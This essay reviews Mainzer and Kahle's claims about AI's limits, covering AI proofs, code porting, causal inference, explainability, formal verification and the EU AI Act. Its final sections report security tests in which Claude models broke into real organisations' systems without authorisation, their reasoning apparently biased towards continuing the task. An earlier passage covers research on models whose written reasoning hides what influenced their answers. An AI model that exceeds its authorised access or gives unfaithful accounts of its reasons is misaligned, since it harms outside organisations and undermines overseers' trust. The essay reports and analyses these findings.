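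Frieder and colleagues also compare ChatGPT with an older network, which Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained in 2019 only on pairs of mathematical problems and solutions. It solved nearly all of 500 test integrals and did better than the commercial programs Mathematica, Maple and MATLAB, which had about 30 seconds per integral. ChatGPT averaged 2.51 on integrals from the same collection. So three years before the book appeared, a network had learned a demanding kind of symbolic calculation from examples alone. It helped that examples are easy to produce in this field, because a computer can differentiate a random formula and use the result as an integration exercise.

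### Learning to work in steps

A language model writes its answer piece by piece and can do only a fixed amount of calculation for each piece, so a long calculation does not fit into an immediate answer. But if the model writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps. It can then learn to add numbers one column at a time. Each column contains two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 possible cases, all common in random sums. Even the one-in-a-billion chain of carries is then a series of familiar steps.

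Developers now train models to work this way by rewarding correct results. *DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, describes the procedure. A model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a simple program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Training then makes solutions that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. One version was trained without the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, and its success rate on a competition for American school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps, which nobody had programmed it to do. Mainzer's essay mentions reinforcement learning but describes it as comparing generated texts with examples. Rewarding correct answers differs from this because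 a solution can earn the reward without resembling any text in the training data.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One group of internal features estimates the size of the result, at around 92. Another works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. The model's explanation, when prompted for one, was instead the school method of carrying. The features for the last digit were also active in quite different texts, such as when predicting the year of a journal issue from its volume number. The model had therefore learned its own method from data, rather than a list of sums or the school rule, and this method carries over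 to new contexts. That contradicts Mainzer's statement that ChatGPT-like systems know numbers only as far as they can extract them from texts.

Learning from data does not guarantee correct results. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, a calculation with a hundred independent steps comes out right about 90 per cent of the time, and one with a thousand steps only 37 per cent. Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) still defend a limit of this sort in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*. Their alternative, sphere neural networks, handles syllogisms (arguments such as "all Greeks are human, all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal") without training data. If "symbolic-level" means never making a mistake, their thesis is plausible, but human mathematicians, who find proofs by fallible means and then check them, don't meet that standard either.

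### From the Olympiad to an open conjecture

Olympiad problems require no advanced theory, but solving each one takes an idea, as with the chessboard problem. They were among the tasks GPT-4 failed in 2023. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100 per cent on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so.

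Mainzer and Kahle's doubt concerned the background knowledge of working mathematicians. The local smoothing conjecture from 1991 is a better test of this than a contest problem, which has a known solution and takes a gifted teenager a few hours. A wave can pile up sharply in one place at a single moment, and the conjecture gives an exact measure of how much milder this becomes on average over a stretch of time. It implies several other central conjectures of the field in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025.

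OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026. A version in Lean, a proof assistant, followed a day later, and the company published both on 26 October, as it described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Memorisation can't explain this result, because no earlier proof existed.

The doubt in the preface can be read in two ways. If Mainzer and Kahle meant that AI might never find proofs that depend on a large body of background knowledge, the result has proved them wrong. They may instead have meant that AI would not find proofs the way mathematicians do. That could still be true, just as the model adds 36 and 59 differently from how we do. But then the doubt describes a difference in method rather than a limit on what AI can achieve.

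### Writing programs and factoring numbers

Mainzer and Kahle are less dismissive of automated programming in the book than Mainzer is in the essay. They treat training a network as a form of programming, and in a note to the fourth chapter they list its advantages: it is faster, needs no trained computer scientist and can handle problems too intricate to program directly.

In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he had moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines. Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, produced the Rust version in 11 days. A port is easier than a new design because the old program specifies what the new one has to do, but Claude had no Rust version of Bun to copy. Every programmer recombines familiar elements, as Claude arguably did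 here, and Mainzer himself writes that originality in human culture often consists of a small variation on the familiar. If recombination can yield half a million lines of working software, describing Claude's work that way does not show a limit to what machines can program.

The book's example of mathematics with practical consequences is RSA encryption. In a toy version, the owner of the key chooses two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. A sender encrypts the message 4 by dividing 4³ = 64 by 33 and keeping the remainder, 31. The owner decrypts it by dividing 31⁷ by 33, which leaves the remainder 4. The owner calculates the secret exponent 7 from the two primes, using the fact that 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can factor the published number can therefore read the messages.

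Mainzer and Kahle use this to argue that security rests on mathematical background knowledge, and the best classical methods of factoring support their claim. These methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For example, dividing 41² by 1649 leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. The product 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, and 114 − 80 = 34 shares the factor 17 with 1649, which is 17 × 97. This method would be hard to discover from a table of numbers and their factors, however long.

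The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 it was broken twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines, but they discovered no new way of factoring. The mathematics was human background knowledge, as Mainzer and Kahle would expect, but the programming was work that Mainzer's essay declares impossible for a chatbot. Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors. Many current systems use 2048-bit keys, and Shor's algorithm would threaten those too if someone built a large enough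 quantum computer.

### Did proof assistants make the difference?

Mainzer and Kahle have a good reply to all this, because they claimed only that learning was not enough by itself, and Mainzer explicitly recommends combining it with proof assistants. The fourth chapter cites the best-known early success of these assistants, Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq. If the recent results came from systems that combine the two, they would confirm the book's view.

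Some machines that learn from data can prove theorems. AlphaProof, a system by Google DeepMind, writes its proofs in the formal language Lean, which checks each attempt. The results guide both the training and the search. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. Together with a second program for geometry, it reached the level of a silver medal. AlphaProof is hybrid AI in the sense of the book's first chapter.

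A year later, however, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level with language models that worked in ordinary language throughout, and people graded the proofs. Models also found the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, and the Lean version, which made the proof certain, came the day after. It is unclear what part tools like Lean played in the perfect scores of 2026.

In software, the two sides are harder to separate. Rust's compiler rejects any program that breaks the language's rules on types, so a rule-based system constantly corrects an agent that writes Rust. The agents that broke the factoring records were improving a conventional program, whose result anyone can check by multiplying. Even DeepSeek's training used a simple checker, though the finished model works without it. Mainzer and Kahle could count all of these as hybrids, but comparing a final answer with the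 correct one is very different from the logical and knowledge-based methods they had in mind.

Their recommendation is more convincing as advice about trust. A long proof by a language model may contain a mistake that takes experts weeks to find, and Lean can rule this out, which further training cannot do. Someone still has to make sure that the statement in Lean is the conjecture, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes that statement.

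## Causes, explanations and responsibility in the use of AI

Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from its axioms, but a doctor who consults a machine needs assurance that a treatment will help the patient. In his 2025 essay, Mainzer moves from this practical problem to an ethical one. Statistical learning finds correlations, but people making decisions have to know causes, because their decisions change something in the world. The causes of a large neural network's outputs are also hidden, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a mistake.

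### When a correlation misleads

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of whom took a certain drug:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Mildly ill | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

A program that learns only from the bottom row will correctly predict that patients on the drug do worse. They do worse because doctors gave the drug mostly to the severely ill, who recover less often with or without it. Within each group the drug helps, so advising patients against it on the basis of this prediction would be harmful.

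If severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and recovery, we can calculate what would happen if everyone took the drug. Half of all patients are severely ill, so the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. If nobody took it, the rate would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Mainzer cites, writes the recovery rate among patients who took the drug as P(recovery | drug), which is 58% here, and the rate if everyone took it as P(recovery | do(drug)), which is 70%.

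An extra column for blood pressure isn't enough for the program to determine whether the drug helps. Suppose the first two rows recorded high and normal blood pressure a week after treatment began, and the doctors had assigned the drug by tossing a coin. Then the drug itself would be raising many patients' blood pressure, and this would be part of its effect. The bottom row would now correctly show that the drug does harm. The numbers are the same in both cases, and we couldn't determine which case is true by adding a million more patients in the same proportions.

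Mainzer is therefore right that statistical learning without causal knowledge is "blind" (an echo of Kant's "intuitions without concepts are blind"), however much data and computing power it has. But he wants causal models that rest on the laws of the field in question, such as those of physics or cell biology, and the example doesn't require that much. It was enough to know whether the illness came before the treatment. A randomised trial needs even less, because chance alone decides who gets the drug. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

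Sometimes observation alone is enough to infer causes, given certain assumptions. In *Recognizing Patterns, Finding Causes*, Jakob Runge, a professor of AI in the sciences, tells Zimmermann that these assumptions are that every correlation in the data comes from some causal relationship and that every causal relationship leaves a statistical trace. For example, rain and a sprinkler on a timer are independent, but both wet the grass. On days when the grass is wet, they are correlated, since the sprinkler must have run if it did not rain. Under these assumptions, this pattern rules out wet grass as a cause of either. Runge adds that such methods cannot yet handle large amounts of unstructured data, and that they exclude wrong explanations more reliably than they confirm right ones.

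Runge also doubts that current AI models learn laws of nature. AI weather models do well because most weather resembles earlier weather, whereas climate change leads to conditions that are not in any record. This is a good example of Mainzer's point that what a network learns depends on the distribution of its data. The point applies less directly to language models, whose training texts include physics textbooks and reports of randomised trials. Much like most people, these models can learn causal claims that others established by experiment.

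Mainzer sees an old dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant behind all this. In his account, Hume held that we know only impressions, such as lightning and thunder, and associate them by habit because they often occur together. Kant replied that reason can form causal hypotheses and test them by experiment, as physicists had done since Galileo. Machine learning would then be an implementation of Hume's theory.

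Hume and Kant both held more complicated views than this. Hume also gave rules for judging causes and effects. One is to look for the single circumstance in which two cases differ, which is close to an experiment. Kant thought that we need experience to know particular causal laws, but he did not regard the principle that every event has a cause as a hypothesis. The comparison still works for the hospital table, where the decisive assumption has to come from outside the numbers.

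Symbolic AI had its own difficulty with the effects of actions, the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. If a robot carries a box from the kitchen to the hall, a rule can state that the box is now in the hall. But the program can't infer from that rule that the box is still red or that the kitchen lamp is still on. With 50 actions and 100 facts, a programmer might need almost 5,000 rules about what stays the same. The usual remedy is a general rule that nothing changes unless a known cause changes it. This works in a small, closed world, but it fails if the list of causes is incomplete. For example, if no rule states that moving a box also moves its contents, the program will infer that a cat asleep in the box is still in the kitchen.

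### Asking a machine for its reasons

The second problem is that a network with billions of connections can be a black box. Mainzer writes that statistical physics can describe how such a system behaves as a whole, but the number of parameters can be so large that nobody can find the local cause of a particular output. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the same reason for regulating AI, because if nobody can find out why a system rejected a job application, it is difficult to judge whether the applicant was treated unfairly.

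However, the causes of a disease differ from the causes of a network's diagnosis, and Mainzer moves rather quickly from one to the other. A simple formula that advises against the drug because of the bottom row would be transparent but wrong. A network trained on randomised trials could correctly predict the effect of a drug even if nobody could interpret its weights. Causal learning would therefore improve the advice, but it would not make the network more transparent.

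Mainzer and Kahle's "Why?" test, which was meant to expose a black box, is about the network's own reasons. It fails to distinguish machines from people in conversation, because current models answer such questions fluently. Mainzer also grants in his essay that ChatGPT passes the Turing test in many fields. Memorised arguments can't explain all of these answers, since a model can also justify its verdict on a document written after its training.

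The test is still useful if we ask whether the stated reasons are the real ones, but people do not always pass this version either. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. Because the two versions differed only in the hint, they could infer that the hint caused a change in the answer. When it did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of cases on average,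 and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The experiment covers only cases in which something irrelevant influenced the answer, so these figures don't show what share of all the models' explanations are true.

A more serious case came up in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The company at first thought that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation, because they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that it was simulated. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew this explanation.

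The researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. If the model attacked because it believed that nothing was real, clearer signs that the system was real should have made it attack less. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were also much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The company concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

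The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so its assumption had influenced its behaviour. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether the reasons a model gives are true. This supports Mainzer and Kahle's distrust of black boxes better than their original test did, but such experiments also show that researchers can learn something about the causes inside them.

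### Proving that a network is safe

Mainzer concludes from the black box problem that a safety-critical system would need formal verification, a mathematical proof that it has a certain property, because testing finds only the faults that the tests happen to trigger. The point about testing is sound. If a fault affects one input in a million, ten thousand random tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing it.

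The book cites *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) for how such a proof might work. The user writes linear inequalities that describe a forbidden combination of inputs and outputs, such as "another aircraft is close ahead, and the network advises no change of course". The program then either finds an input that produces this combination or proves that none exists.

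The difficulty comes from the network's units. A common type, called ReLU, calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we knew which of the two cases applied to each unit, the network would be a system of linear equations and inequalities, and we could solve it with a standard method. But 50 units already allow 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, about a quadrillion.

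Ehlers therefore first replaces the exact behaviour of each unit with a larger region with straight edges. If c lies between −1 and 3, the unit's output d satisfies d ≥ 0, d ≥ c and d ≤ ¾(c + 1). For c = 1 the true output is 1, while the region allows anything from 1 to 1.5. If the forbidden combination is impossible even with these larger regions, the real network can't reach it either, and the program has ruled out a huge number of cases at once. Otherwise the program fixes some units to one of their two cases and tries again.

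Earlier methods had struggled with networks of 6 and 26 units. Ehlers applied his method to collision avoidance and the recognition of handwritten digits. Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification programs in an annual competition, and the best can now handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. These programs typically prove narrow properties, for instance that no slight change to a particular picture alters its classification, but nobody can prove that a large language model will never give dangerous advice.

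Faster computers alone won't close this gap. As Ehlers points out, nobody has a formal description of what distinguishes a 2 from a 7 in every handwriting, which is why people train networks for the task. Without such a description, we can verify the network only against selected cases. Formal verification therefore has the same limit as symbolic AI and can't fully make up for the weaknesses of statistical AI.

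For ordinary software, however, AI can help with formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote formal proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from these libraries and show that they don't crash on inputs below 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

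Claude, a neural network, wrote these proofs, but nobody has verified Claude itself. The proofs also show why this may not always be necessary. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because a small, verified checker rejects every invalid one. A black box can therefore produce trustworthy results where such a checker exists. There is none for hiring decisions or most medical diagnoses, which is where the ethical questions arise.

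### Dignity, responsibility and the law

The fourth chapter's bibliography, a good guide to the book's ethics, quotes Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could also want as a universal law. Under this rule, an employer who rejects applicants on the advice of a system that nobody understands would have to accept that others may judge him in the same way. In his essay, Mainzer bases the ethics of AI on human dignity and autonomy, as protected by democratic constitutions, and wants AI to serve people. This is closer to another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating people merely as means.

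Mainzer's chain of argument needs a distinction made by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who is also in the bibliography. Hart describes a captain who is responsible for his ship because of his position. If he gets drunk and the ship sinks, he is also responsible in the sense that he caused the loss. Whether he was sane enough to be responsible for his actions is a third question, and whether a court will hold him liable is a fourth.

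An AI system can cause damage without being liable for it, just as a storm can. But Mainzer goes too far if he means that responsibility always requires knowledge of the causes inside a network. A hospital can be responsible for the systems it uses even if nobody can trace an error to particular weights. German law already makes the owner of a pet dog liable for a bite, even if nobody can explain why the dog bit. We need to know the causes, however, to decide whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor made the mistake, and to prevent similar mistakes.

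The chapter also cites Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Jonas demanded that we act so that human life on earth can continue. When a technology's consequences are uncertain, he wanted us to give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

The chapter's political sources come from China and Europe, which have very different systems. China's 2014 plan for a social credit system aimed to make companies, officials and citizens more trustworthy by recording their conduct and rewarding or punishing it. In practice, the system has consisted mainly of blacklists and company records, with no single national score for every citizen. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for a law on AI would have banned social scoring by public authorities and set stricter rules for riskier uses. The German standardisation roadmap of 2020, which Mainzer helped to steer, was meant to turn such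 principles into technical standards and recommended a quick check of how critical each application is.

Schwartmann and Köhler report in *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt* that negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament agreed on the AI law in December 2023, after almost three days of talks. They also argue that users need to be able to understand how an AI system works. In a lecture that month, Mainzer said that the problem is how people use AI and warned the EU against overregulating it.

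This warning is hard to reconcile with Mainzer's own standard for safety. The AI Act requires documentation, risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems, but no mathematical proof that a network is safe. If legislators took his call for formal verification literally, they would have to ban most neural networks from the operating theatre. Jonas's rule also supports more caution than Mainzer's lecture does.

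The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages, according to the law firm Cooley. According to the European Commission, the Act now prohibits nine practices. Eight of the bans, including the one on social scoring, took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, follows in December 2026. High-risk uses include software that grades exams, sorts job applications or assists in robotic surgery. For some decisions made with such systems, Article 86 gives the people affected a right to an explanation of the system's role. This is a legal version of the "Why?" test, except that people put the question to the organisation that used the system.

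Companies now have more time to comply with the most demanding rules. The amendment extending the deadlines took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Under the timetable in CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and lifts from 2 August 2028. The transparency rules were not postponed in the same way and have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

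Some critics share Mainzer's worry. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly delayed the rules, although it was presented as a simplification. Since the high-risk rules do not yet apply, there is little evidence of whether they are too strict.

### Harm from a system's own conduct

Mainzer thinks the problem lies in human use, but many AI safety researchers think a capable system can also cause harm that neither its developers nor its users intended. The incidents of 2026 are relevant evidence, since nobody had asked the Claude models to break into outside companies' systems.

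Mainzer could reply that people made most of the mistakes. All four incidents happened in security exercises in which the models were supposed to attack a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Nobody had told the models which systems were off limits, and the usual safeguards were switched off for the tests. Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents. It found that the models had no goals beyond the assigned task and did not try to hide anything, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

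This reply is a good account of who is responsible, but a weaker explanation of the harm. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The human errors were the same each time, so the difference must come from the models. The exact figures may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

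Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access deliberately rather than by accident, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

People trained these models, as Mainzer could reply, but this extends the problem from the use of AI to its development. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Mainzer himself writes that even the developers of a network cannot fully understand or control what happens inside it. If he is right, careful use is not enough to make the network safe.
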